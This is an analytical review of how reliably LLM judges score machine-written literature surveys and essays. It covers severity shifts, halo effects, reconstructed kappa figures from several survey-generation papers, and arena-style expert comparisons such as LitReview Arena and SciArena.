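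The judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human scores (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above them (Llama 3.3 70B). This 219-point spread was not visible in the judges' correlations with the human scores, which were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

The human scores came from essay-correction websites with undocumented raters, so the zero point is uncertain, but this does not affect the differences between judges. Sunkavalli also tested eleven of the judges on four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained people. The two markers' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned a range equal to 15% to 33% of it, depending on the essay set.

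The Portuguese scores varied for the following reasons:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total | Does repeating the same judge reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 56.7% | No (real differences) |
| Differences between essay topics | 836 | 3.5% | No |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 16.7% | No |
| Judge's reaction to a topic | 245 | 1.0% | No |
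| Judge's reaction to an essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | No |
| Variation between runs | 1,877 | 7.8% | Yes |

The last four rows add up to 9,641, so one grade of an essay from a randomly chosen judge differs from the average of many such judges with a standard deviation of √9,641, or 98 points. Averaging ten runs of that judge reduces this to 89 points. Averaging one run from each of three randomly chosen judges reduces it to 57.

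When one judge grades every essay and only the differences between scores matter, the judge's severity has no effect. The standard deviation of the error is then 75 points for a single run and 61 for an unlimited number, so repetition leaves most of the error in place.

Sunkavalli ran the judges at temperature 0.7, which caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. Temperature hardly affected how harshly the judges graded, and lowering it to 0 changed no judge's average by more than nine points.

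Updating a judge model can change how severely it grades. All five version changes in the study shifted severity, including a drop of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and a rise of 125 points between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 133-point shift would equal about 1.2 points, over four times DeepSurvey's lead over SurveyForge. The smallest shift, 19 points, would equal 0.17. Developers therefore shouldn't compare a new system's scores with published scores from an older version of the judge. Regrading 20 fixed essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays.

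Sunkavalli measured the halo effect as the correlation that remains between the five sub-scores after accounting for the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each criterion. When six cheaper judges gave all five sub-scores in one reply, the median correlation was 0.31. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call lowered it to 0.16. If the errors in the sub-scores are this correlated, averaging all five removes as much error as averaging 2.2 independent scores when they come from one reply, and 3.0 when they come from separate calls.

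It is unclear whether LLM judges show a stronger halo effect than people do. The planned comparison suggested that they did, but it used different essays and criteria for each group. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and criteria, no judge showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. In DeepSurvey, LiRA scored 8.4 for organization and 1.4 for relevance, so any halo was at least not strong enough to make all sub-scores move together.

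### What item response theory adds

A low average score could mean weak texts or a strict judge. Item response theory, which exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can separate these explanations. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version called the graded response model:

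P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the text, β_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving at least k, and α sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. Suppose a text has θ = 0.5 and two judges have α = 2. A lenient judge with a threshold β_4 of 0 gives the text at least a 4 with a probability of 73%. For a strict judge with a threshold of 1, the probability is 27%, even though the text's quality in the model is the same.

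Choi and colleagues had seven models judge summaries, chatbot replies and images, using an original prompt and versions of it with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They fitted the statistical model separately to each judge's scores, treating the prompt versions like questions in an exam. They then checked whether the prompt version affected how closely scores tracked estimated quality, and how much of the variation in estimated quality was not due to estimation error. No judge passed both checks on every criterion.

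Choi and colleagues also compared each judge's quality estimates with estimates from human ratings. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimates rose with the human scores, but at different rates. The researchers call this a calibration mismatch, which rescaling might correct. For the visual quality of edited images, the judges' estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose. The researchers call this a validity gap, because the judges seem to be measuring something else. The image judges had marginal reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, where 1 means no estimation error, even though their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

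Comparing this design's quality estimates with human ones would not reveal a judge's leniency, because each judge has its own quality scale centred on zero. A judge that raised every score by one level would get different thresholds but the same quality estimates. Sunkavalli used a related model, the many-facet Rasch model, in which all the judges share one quality estimate per essay, human scores fix the zero point, and each judge's severity is a separate number. That version is more useful for survey evaluation, though it requires several judges to grade the same surveys.

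Neither model automatically detects self-preference. Choi and colleagues suggest adding a test for differential item functioning, which exam boards use to find questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group of students. Here, the test would check whether a judge scores texts from one model family higher than their estimated quality predicts.

### When a panel of judges cancels errors

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that differ between them but keeps the errors they share. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives an example of shared error. Nine people and two small open models scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times.

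| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with human average | Average error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | +23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | +9.5 points |

Both judges were very consistent, and the more consistent one was further from the human scores. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531, more than either did with the human average (0.275 and 0.340). If human-rated quality were the only thing the judges' scores had in common, they would correlate at about 0.09, the product of those two correlations. Something else must therefore have influenced both judges' scores.

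Averaging the two judges' scores, after putting them on the same scale, would give a correlation of about 0.35 with the human scores, hardly better than Qwen2.5 alone. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, the correlation would have been about 0.42.

The judges were small models, and they graded answers by GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. Half the answers were no longer than 77 characters. The human annotators also agreed suspiciously closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the trained essay markers in Sunkavalli's English sets. The results are therefore little evidence of how often current models are both this stable and this far from human scores.

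In the essay study, which used stronger models, all eleven judges graded more harshly than the human markers on all four English sets. Their average score was too low by about 19% of the scale, and adding similar judges would not have corrected it. Judges of surveys seem to grade too leniently when they have no reference, so developers can't assume they know whether a panel will be too harsh or too lenient.

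Removing a shared error requires human scores. Sunkavalli used some human-marked essays to estimate each judge's average offset, then subtracted it from that judge's scores on other essays. This reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten marked essays and to 160 with 100. Adjusting the spread of the scores as well reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained, because adjusting a judge's whole scale can't correct its disagreements with human markers about particular essays.

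The correction may also apply only to the rubric that produced it. Replacing the five sub-scores with one overall score changed the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A developer who changes a survey rubric would then need new human marks, and even ten surveys of typical length contain about 200,000 words.

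## Agreement with small expert panels in survey-generation studies

Few researchers have collected human grades for whole surveys, because surveys take so long to read. In *SURVEYFORGE*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2025) paid computer scientists $50 an hour to evaluate surveys by SurveyForge and AutoSurvey, and each survey took one to three hours. SurveyForge's surveys are about 64,000 tokens long, or roughly 45,000 words. Anyone who finished one in an hour would have read 750 words a minute, about three times ordinary reading speed, so some experts probably skimmed.

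Three other groups have compared a judge with a panel of experts and published kappas. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2025) did so in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Hierarchical Citation Graph for Automated Survey Generation*, which introduced a rival system, SurveyG, and tested it against SurveyForge. The other two comparisons are in *DeepSurvey-Bench* and Yang and colleagues' DeepSurvey paper.

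| Study | Judge | Experts | Material | Verdicts behind kappa | Judge-human kappa | Human-human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 with PhDs | 100 pairs of surveys | Win or loss (inferred) | 0.72 outlines, 0.65 content | 0.79 outlines, 0.71 content |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20, two per topic | 200 surveys | Unclear, from scores of 0 to 100 | 0.70 outlines, 0.61 content | 0.75 outlines, 0.71 content |
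| *DeepSurvey-Bench* | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 40 surveys | Scores of 1 to 5 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| Yang and colleagues | Probably MiMo | Probably 4 per topic | Probably 6 pairs of surveys | A, B or Tie | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the judge agrees with experts slightly less than experts agree with each other. All four groups were validating their own evaluation methods, so they had little reason to publish a low kappa. The kappas also measure agreement about different things.

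### How SurveyForge's scores became categories

Yan and colleagues' judge returns a single number from 0 to 100. For outlines, it awards up to 30 points each for avoiding repeated topics and for balanced sections, and up to 20 each for a clear hierarchy and a logical order. For content, it first reads a human-written survey on the topic, then scores structure, relevance and coverage separately. Kappa is calculated from categories, but the paper doesn't explain how the scores were converted into them.

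SurveyForge and AutoSurvey each wrote ten surveys on each of ten topics. In the published results for content, SurveyForge won 69% of the comparisons according to the judge's scores and 70% according to the experts. If there were 100 pairs and the judge and the experts picked the same winner in 85 of them, chance agreement would be 0.69 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.30 = 0.576. Kappa would then be (0.85 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.6462, which matches the published value to four decimal places.

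The same method reproduces the published kappas for outlines. SurveyForge won 73% of comparisons according to the judge and 74% according to the experts. If the judge and experts agreed on 89 of 100 pairs, their kappa would be 0.7177, as published. If two experts each preferred SurveyForge's outline in 74 pairs and agreed on 92, their kappa would be 0.7921, also as published. It is very unlikely that three kappas would match exactly by coincidence. The kappas almost certainly measure agreement about which of two surveys is better, regardless of the size of the scores.

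The win rates and the number of matches also fix the rest of the table for content:

| | Experts: SurveyForge | Experts: AutoSurvey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: SurveyForge | 62 | 7 | 69 |
| Judge: AutoSurvey | 8 | 23 | 31 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Yan and colleagues treat the closeness of the two win rates, 69% and 70%, as evidence that the judge is reliable. This is weak evidence because the judge's seven errors in one direction and eight in the other nearly cancel. A judge that picked SurveyForge at random 69% of the time would produce almost the same win rate as the experts but agree with them on only about 58% of pairs. Kappa is better evidence because it reflects the judge's success in finding 23 of the 30 cases in which the experts preferred AutoSurvey.

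The experts agreed with each other on the content of about 87 or 88 pairs, and the judge agreed with them on only two or three fewer. If the 100 pairs were independent, the approximate 95% interval for the judge's content kappa would be 0.48 to 0.81, which includes the experts' 0.71. The true interval is probably wider because the pairs came from only ten topics. The study shows that the judge does much better than chance, but it can't show whether the judge is slightly worse than an expert or just as good.

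Every panel member had a PhD and had published at least one peer-reviewed paper on their assigned topic, and none knew which system had written which survey. They also attended a training session and worked from the same guidelines as the judge, which makes the comparison fair but probably also raises agreement. The kappa is evidence that the judge applies the developers' criteria much as a trained expert does, but not that experts would have chosen those criteria themselves. For example, an expert who cares most about whether a survey explains a disagreement in the field has no obvious place to record that in an outline rubric with 30 points for balanced sections.

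This study was also expensive. If two experts read each of 200 surveys, the reading took 400 to 1,200 hours and cost $20,000 to $60,000, while SurveyForge can write a survey for 43 cents.

### SurveyG: the judge's margin depends on how it is asked

Nguyen and colleagues recruited twelve computer science PhD students and eight senior AI engineers, and assigned two to each of ten topics. For each topic, the two experts and GPT-4o scored ten surveys by SurveyG and ten by SurveyForge, with the name of the system hidden. They gave every survey an outline score and five content scores, all from 0 to 100.

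The paper also doesn't explain how scores were converted into categories. The categories can't have been the raw scores, because an unweighted kappa of 0.61 would then require an expert to give exactly the same score as GPT-4o for more than 60% of the surveys. The raters may have been compared on wins and losses, as in the SurveyForge study, or on score bands. SurveyForge's outline prompt, which SurveyG's evaluation follows, calls 90 to 100 "exceptional" and 80 to 89 "strong", with three lower bands. Bands would work badly for content, since GPT-4o's average scores for the two systems all lie between 87 and 96 and most surveys would fall into the top two bands.

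Agreement on wins would show that GPT-4o can identify which system did better, while agreement on bands would also show that its scores are at roughly the right level.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated kappa for each topic but published only the averages. A kappa of 0.6 from 20 surveys has a standard error of about 0.18 if the raters use two categories equally often, so the average of ten topics has a standard error of about 0.06. The 95% interval for the judge's content kappa is then about 0.49 to 0.72, which just includes the experts' 0.71. The judge's shortfall on content is 0.11, compared with 0.06 in the SurveyForge study, but it could still be mostly sampling error.

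The win rates are more informative because the judge produced them in two ways. In one, it scored each survey separately and the higher score won. In the other, it saw both surveys and chose one.

| Comparison | SurveyG wins by separate scores | SurveyG wins by direct comparison | SurveyG wins according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full survey | 61.15% | 72.25% | 64% |
| Outline | 55% | 58% | 55% |

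On full surveys, the experts gave SurveyG a lead of 28 percentage points (64% to 36%). Direct comparison gave it a lead of 44.5 points, while separate scoring came within three points of the experts. Nguyen and colleagues describe both results as strong alignment, which is generous to direct comparison. The two methods gave nearly the same result for outlines in the SurveyForge study (73% and 75%), but the SurveyG results show that a kappa obtained with one method doesn't automatically validate the other, even if the model and the surveys are the same.

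The agreement test used only GPT-4o as a judge, so it does not validate other judge models, including the three others that Nguyen and colleagues used for their main results. On structure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored SurveyG 9.5 points above SurveyForge and GPT-4o scored it 1.2 points above, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored SurveyForge 3.7 points above SurveyG. Running the other three judges on the surveys that the experts had already read could have shown which judge came closest to the experts' scores.

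### Experts who use the judge's own scale

The human evaluation in *DeepSurvey-Bench* comes closest to directly testing the LLM judges' scores. Two doctoral students and an experienced researcher graded 40 surveys written by AutoSurvey, SurveyX and SurveyForge. Using the same rubric as the three LLM judges, they scored each survey from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as critical analysis and the identification of research gaps.

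Agreement was very high. Averaged over the seven criteria, Cohen's kappa was 0.82 to 0.85 between pairs of people, 0.81 to 0.82 between pairs of judges and 0.85 to 0.86 between judges and people. On individual criteria, kappa between judges and people ranged from 0.76 to 0.91.

These values are surprisingly high for such subjective criteria. Most scores must have been 3s and 4s, because the experts' averages for the three systems ranged from 3.24 to 4.00. If the scores split evenly between 3 and 4, an unweighted kappa of 0.85 would require identical scores on 37 of the 40 surveys. A weighted kappa of 0.85 would be easier to reach, but it would still mean closer agreement than most paper reviewers would expect from two colleagues judging the depth of a comparison.

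The judges also agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other, which is odd. In a simple model with two equally common labels and independent errors, the kappa between two raters is the product of their kappas with the correct label. Judge-human agreement should then lie between the judge-judge and human-human values, at about 0.82. The observed agreement is higher possibly because the comparison used the experts' average or consensus score, which is less noisy than any one expert's score. The results table is consistent with this, since it has one row per judge and doesn't separate the three experts. If so, the human-human figures are too low a baseline, because they compare individual experts with each other. A fairer baseline would compare each expert with the consensus of the other two.

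The average scores measure leniency more directly. The surveys written with GPT-4o have 21 averages, one for each combination of three systems and seven criteria. The judges' average was higher than the experts' in all 21 cases, but by only 0.01 to 0.13 points, with a mean difference of 0.08. The judges' averages may cover more surveys than the experts' 40, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it is good evidence that three recent models can give scores close to a human panel's on this rubric, whereas Sun and colleagues' judge gave near-perfect scores when it had no reference. The judges and the experts also ranked the same system first on every criterion.

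The panel's endorsement applies only to this rubric. In a separate analysis of 40 surveys, *DeepSurvey-Bench* compares its ranking with those from three older benchmarks. The Spearman correlation was only 0.48 with SurveyForge's benchmark (also called SurveyBench, but unrelated to Sun and colleagues' project of the same name), and 0.44 and 0.40 with the other two. SurveyForge's judge and the newer judges had both agreed well with experts, yet they ranked the same surveys quite differently, probably because the two panels were asked about different qualities. SurveyForge's content rubric covers structure, relevance and coverage, while the newer one rewards critical comparison and research guidance.

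### DeepSurvey's agreement figures

Yang and colleagues report agreement between pairs of raters and within the whole panel, with a random rater as a control:

| Rater | Mean Cohen's kappa with an expert | Fleiss' kappa of a panel that includes the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.6958 | 0.6578 |
| LLM judge | 0.6463 | 0.6398 |
| Random rater | −0.0016 | 0.2462 |

The random rater picks A, B or Tie with equal probability. In the second and third rows of the panel column, the judge or the random rater replaces one expert at a time. The judge's agreement is much closer to an expert's than to the random rater's on both measures. On the scale from the random rater to an expert, the judge is about 93% of the way up on Cohen's kappa and 96% on Fleiss' kappa, although the panel figure is less sensitive because the remaining experts' ratings dilute the effect of each replacement.

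The result for the random rater also allows a rough estimate of raw agreement. It is consistent with a chance agreement of about 55% among the experts, which would mean that two experts gave the same verdict about 86% of the time and the judge matched an expert about 84% of the time.

These results are good if they hold for the comparisons that matter. Whether they do depends on which surveys the experts read, but Yang and colleagues don't identify the surveys or give the number of items when they describe the agreement test.

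### The blinded comparison with human-written surveys

The probable source is the paper's human preference study. Yang and colleagues chose six published surveys from 2025 and had DeepSurvey write a survey on each topic, after removing the human-written version from the papers it could use. For each topic, four volunteers with experience of academic writing in the field read both surveys without knowing where they came from. They answered A, B or Tie on core quality, writing quality, content depth and overall quality, which gives 24 verdicts per question.

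DeepSurvey won all 24 verdicts on content depth and 20 of 24 on overall quality (83.3%). On writing quality, it won 12, lost 10 and tied 2.

The panel preferred DeepSurvey on depth for all six topics, but this is a small sample. If each topic counts once, the 95% interval for the share of similar topics on which such a panel would prefer DeepSurvey runs from 54% to 100%. Five of the six topics concern AI agents, reasoning models or robotics, and the sixth concerns wireless communication. However, 20 of the 25 topics in the main comparison are in biology, medicine, psychology and materials science, so the panel provides no direct evidence about the judge on those 20.

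There is little evidence from fields outside computer science. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) covers medicine as well as computer science and compares generated surveys with human-written ones, partly to avoid the bias of LLM judges. But Zhang and colleagues object to relying on a single reference, so a judge still needs to be validated.

The preference study appears to have supplied the data for the kappas, although Yang and colleagues never say so. The study and the kappa calculation both use the labels A, B and Tie, and in both, every item has the same number of raters and no verdicts are missing. The paper's main text also describes no other study in which experts compared surveys.

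If the Fleiss' kappa of 0.6578 is right, there were probably 24 items, one for each combination of six topics and four questions. The overall verdicts alone would give six items, but with four raters and three labels, no combination of votes on six items produces that kappa. Some combinations of votes on 24 items do.

With 24 items, a kappa of 0.65 between one expert and the judge would have an approximate 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.97. Averaging over the experts narrows this interval somewhat, but the overlap between the four questions widens it. The difference between the judge's mean kappa and the experts' amounts to about half a verdict out of 24.

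The way the surveys were labelled could matter even more. Suppose the kappas used the labels as the experts saw them, with DeepSurvey's text as survey A for three topics and survey B for the other three. A judge that always preferred DeepSurvey, regardless of quality, would match the experts on 56 of the 72 verdicts (78%) for the three questions with published counts. Half its answers would be A and half B, so chance agreement would be only about 49% and its kappa would be about 0.57, not far below the reported 0.65.

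If the labels had instead been "DeepSurvey", "human" and "Tie", the same judge would have a kappa of zero. The SurveyForge figures are consistent with labels of this second kind, which record each verdict as a win for one of the two systems, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Yang and colleagues could resolve the question by recalculating kappa with the survey's source as the label, or by reporting how often the judge also preferred the human survey when experts did.

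The objection matters because a judge may well have a general preference for generated text, like the one in LitReview Arena. The main comparison also contains no human-written surveys, so the judge has to distinguish between five generated surveys on the same topic. Agreement with experts on how DeepSurvey compares with human authors would be indirect evidence that it can do this. Comparing pairs of surveys by DeepSurvey and SurveyForge, as in the SurveyForge and SurveyG studies, would test it directly.

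### How the judge's A, B and Tie verdicts arose

In describing the agreement test, Yang and colleagues don't say how they got verdicts of A, B or Tie from DeepSurvey's main judge, which normally returns eleven scores. They could have shown it both surveys and asked for a choice, or had it score each survey separately and picked the one with the higher score.

One remark suggests that the judge scored each survey separately. The paper defends the weights in its total score by saying that the agreement test validated the formula against expert preferences, which makes sense only if the judge's verdicts came from the totals. If so, the test covers the same procedure as the main results, which is a point in its favour.

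However, separate scoring has a problem with ties. Two totals calculated from eleven sub-scores will rarely be exactly equal, so unless the researchers treated small differences as ties, the judge would almost never answer Tie, and nearly every tie by an expert would count as a disagreement. If they did set such a threshold, the kappa would depend on its size. Only two of the 24 verdicts on writing quality were ties, so the effect is probably small in this study, but it would grow in a comparison between closely matched systems.

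If the judge compared the surveys directly, the kappa would validate a prompt that the main evaluation never used. The difference in prompts could matter, since direct comparison added eleven percentage points to one system's win rate in the SurveyG study.

It is also unclear whether the mean kappa of 0.6463 is for one judge or combines several. The description refers to a panel of "all LLM judges", so there was more than one.

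### Stable scores and matching verdicts

The stability test used scores from 1 to 10, while the agreement test used verdicts of A, B or Tie. Neither test compares the judge's scores with expert scores, because the experts in the preference study gave none.

A judge can be stable across runs and prefer the same survey as the experts, yet give scores far from theirs. Suppose experts would score two surveys 6 and 5, and the judge scores them 9 and 8.9 in every run. The judge passes the tests of stability and preference, but its scores are three to four points too high, and it separates the surveys by a tenth of a point instead of a full point. A judge that scored them 9 and 3 in every run would also pass both tests.

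This matters little for ranking systems, provided the judge gets the order right on enough topics, but it is a problem for claims that depend on the size of a score. DeepSurvey's total of 8.341 doesn't show that experts would call its surveys very good, and its 0.27-point lead over SurveyForge doesn't show how much better they would find it. Similarly, DeepSurvey loses only 0.16 points outside computer science, while competing systems lose between 0.28 and 0.46. Interpreting that as better generalisation requires assuming that the judge is equally strict in every field and that a point means the same thing throughout the scale.

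Having experts use the judge's scale, as *DeepSurvey-Bench* does, would fix this. Two experts could score ten surveys from the main comparison on DeepSurvey's eleven criteria, including at least one survey from each system and several from outside computer science. At SurveyForge's pay rates and reading times, this would cost between $1,000 and $3,000. Ten surveys are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but enough to detect a judge that scores three points too high.

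## Large expert comparisons of literature reviews

Each of the small panels read between 12 and 200 surveys. *LitReview Arena*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, has about 3,000 expert judgments on ten entrants, one of which is human writing. That is enough to rank the entrants and see which ones an LLM judge ranks differently from the experts.

The platform's developers started with more than 3,000 survey papers on artificial intelligence, each published between 2022 and 2025 and cited more than 50 times. They used a language model to summarize each paper as a topic phrase, and every system received the same instruction to conduct a literature review on that topic. The developers recruited 105 people who had written AI papers, asked about their subfields and the papers they knew best, and assigned them matching topics.

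An expert sees two anonymous reviews side by side, in random order, and may look up the papers they cite. The expert compares the reviews on five criteria: literature coverage, claim support (whether the citations back the claims), paper structure, research suggestions and overall utility (which review the expert would rather use as a starting point). For each criterion, the expert chooses A, B, Tie if the reviews are equally good, or Both Bad if both are unusable, and writes down the reasons.

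The size of the dataset is slightly uncertain. An earlier anonymous draft of *LitReview Arena* reported 4,984 votes in its abstract but about 3,000 in its text, and its ratings were the same as those in the final version.

### From verdicts to ratings

The developers turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each system a strength, β, and assumes that system i beats system j with probability

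P = 1 / (1 + exp(β_j − β_i))

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side. If A beats B in three matches out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the model gives A 9 to 1 odds of beating C, a 90% chance, even if A and C were never compared directly.

Ratings usually appear in Elo points, a unit from chess in which a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. A would be 191 points above B and 382 above C. Only the differences matter, because adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction. In chess, ratings change after each game, so the order of the games affects them. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once, so their order has no effect.

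Human drafts ranked first on all five criteria. AI systems won 208 of the 904 decisive matches (23.0%) against human drafts on overall utility. GPT-5.2 was the best AI system overall, 220 points behind the human drafts.

The order of the entrants is safer to use than the size of the rating gaps between them. On the usual scale, GPT-5.2's 220-point deficit against the human drafts means it would win 22% of matches against them, and no other AI system would win more than 10%. Yet the nine systems together won 23.0%, and their combined win rate can't be higher than the best system's. Either the ratings exaggerate the gaps, or nearly all the matches against human drafts involved GPT-5.2.

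### A judge that put human drafts eighth

The developers then gave 500 of the battles to Qwen3-235B, an open model, with the same five questions and no examples. The table compares the two sets of ratings for overall utility, with ranks in parentheses.

| Entrant | Experts | Qwen3-235B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1669 (1) | 310 (8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 (2) | 2490 (1) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 (3) | 2096 (2) |
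| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 (4) | 1068 (4) |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 (5) | 1370 (3) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 (6) | 761 (6) |
| Qwen3-235B | 836 (7) | 923 (5) |
| Grok 4 | 799 (8) | 521 (7) |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 (9) | 251 (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 (10) | 165 (10) |

*LitReview Arena* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.467 between the judge's ranking and the experts', but the correlation between the two published rankings is 0.64. The difference may be because the developers compared the judge with the experts' ranking on only the 500 sampled battles, but they don't say.

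Most of the disagreement is about the human drafts. Without them, the correlation between the two columns rises to 0.97. The only remaining differences are two swaps between adjacent systems, and a Qwen system moves up in both, as we would expect from self-preference.

This is fairly reassuring for papers like DeepSurvey, whose main comparison contains only generated surveys. A judge can be badly wrong about human writing and still rank AI systems much as experts do. But these nine systems differ widely in quality, so the result is weaker evidence about how well a judge ranks systems as close in quality as DeepSurvey and SurveyForge.

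The bias against human writing isn't universal either. In *DeepSurvey-Bench*, human-written surveys average roughly 4.5 to 4.9 out of 5, above the generated ones.

The judge did poorly on single battles. Its accuracy on overall utility was 60.6%, with half credit whenever the expert chose Tie or Both Bad. The human drafts could also explain much of this result. About 30% of all the judgments were decisive matches against human drafts. If the sample had the same mix and the judge had always sided with the AI system, it would have been right in 23% of those matches and would have needed 77% accuracy on the rest to reach the overall figure.

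Experts agreed with each other on overall utility 86.1% of the time. That baseline probably comes from very few cases, because the agreement figures for all five criteria are multiples of 1/36. If two experts judged each of 36 battles, the 95% interval is about 71% to 94%. Qwen3-235B and a second judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed on 74.7% of battles, more often than Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts. The two models therefore share some of their errors.

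### Is coverage easier to judge than structure?

*LitReview Arena* concludes that LLM judges can assess retrieval adequately but fail at assessing synthesis. The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.552 on coverage, 0.467 on structure and 0.430 on research suggestions.

The evidence that LLM judges grade coverage more accurately than structure or research suggestions is weak, although the idea is plausible because a model can recognise well-known papers in a reference list more easily than a good argument about how a field fits together. On single battles, the same judge was slightly less accurate on coverage (58.6%) than on structure (59.8%) and suggestions (62.0%). In the published rankings, the correlation was also lower for coverage (0.50) than for structure (0.65) and suggestions (0.64). Two of the three other judge models the developers tried, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick, did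 better on suggestions than on coverage.

The experts also disagreed with each other about research suggestions, giving the same verdict only 55.6% of the time. The judge's 62.0% is therefore hardly evidence of a weakness specific to the judge, even allowing for the slightly different scoring.

### LitJudge: showing the judge what experts preferred

LitJudge is the developers' attempt to fix the judge without retraining it. It uses the same model and the same questions but adds three kinds of material to the prompt:

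- up to three earlier battles whose reviews have a similar structure, with the experts' verdicts. A program compares the headings and opening sentences to find them.
- up to three earlier battles on similar topics, also with verdicts
- three research gaps taken from human-written drafts, chosen to be relevant but different from one another

The table gives Spearman correlations with the experts' ranking. "Random examples" is a control with the same number of examples, picked without regard to the battle being judged.

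| Judge model and method | Coverage | Structure | Research suggestions | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no examples | 0.552 | 0.467 | 0.430 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-235B, random examples | 0.484 | 0.583 | 0.737 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-235B, LitJudge | 0.576 | 0.649 | 0.842 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, no examples | 0.588 | 0.576 | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LitJudge | 0.594 | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.673 |
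| GPT-5.4, no examples | 0.673 | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.770 |
| GPT-5.4, LitJudge | 0.855 | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 0.779 | 0.704 | 0.758 | 0.809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, LitJudge | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.900 | 0.976 |

LitJudge helps every model on every criterion in the table. For Qwen3-235B, random examples alone account for about half of the improvement in overall utility and three quarters of the improvement in research suggestions. The choice of model matters as much as the calibration, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no examples does slightly better overall than Qwen3-235B with LitJudge. The often-quoted 0.467 comes from the weakest of the four models.

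It is less clear whether the gains would carry over to new topics. The developers used the same 500 battles for calibration and evaluation, and they don't say whether they kept a topic's other battles out of the examples. If they didn't, the search for similar topics would tend to find those battles. A judge comparing a human draft with GPT-5.2's review might then have just seen an example in which the same draft beat Grok 4's review. The developers also ran a separate test that held out 20% of the AI subfields, which should remove the overlap in topics, and they describe the transfer as robust.

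LitJudge may still be partly learning to recognise human writing and vote for it, because the research gaps in the prompt all come from human drafts, and human drafts will win most of the example battles that include them. The original judge's main error was to mark human drafts down, so this alone would raise the correlation a lot. Recomputing the correlations without the human drafts would check for this.

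The correlation of 0.792 also does not show that LitJudge has corrected the error, because a judge that ranked the nine AI systems exactly as the experts did but placed human drafts sixth would score 0.82. *LitReview Arena* does not report LitJudge's rating of the human drafts or its accuracy on single battles. Its abstract calls the result "comparable to inter-expert consistency", but the result is a correlation between rankings, while inter-expert consistency is a percentage of matching verdicts.

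The developers recommend LitJudge for development and triage, not as a replacement for expert review, which seems right. They also warn that a judge calibrated on current experts may reward fashionable topics and familiar styles.

### Judges of scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same voting design for shorter texts. A researcher asks a scientific question, a search system retrieves 30 passages and abstracts, and two randomly chosen models each write an answer with citations. In the first phase, 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences cast 20,832 votes.

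The expert verdicts are more consistent here than in LitReview Arena. Different experts re-judged 400 of the pairs and agreed with the original verdict 82% of the time. When experts re-judged their own pairs at least two weeks later, they repeated their verdict 94% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested LLM judges on 2,000 votes without ties, split evenly between A and B in each discipline. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the votes, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, matched 57.5%. With 2,000 votes, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Because the labels are balanced, chance agreement is 50%, which gives o3 a kappa of 0.30, less than half of what the small survey panels reported.

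Part of the gap probably exists because the pairs are hard to judge. Both answers draw on the same retrieved papers, so they differ less than two surveys by different systems would. The judge also sees only the question and the two answers, so it can't check the citations against the papers. Experts tended to vote for answers whose citations supported the text and against answers with irrelevant or contradictory citations. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether giving the judge the papers would help.

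### Breaking the judgment into small questions

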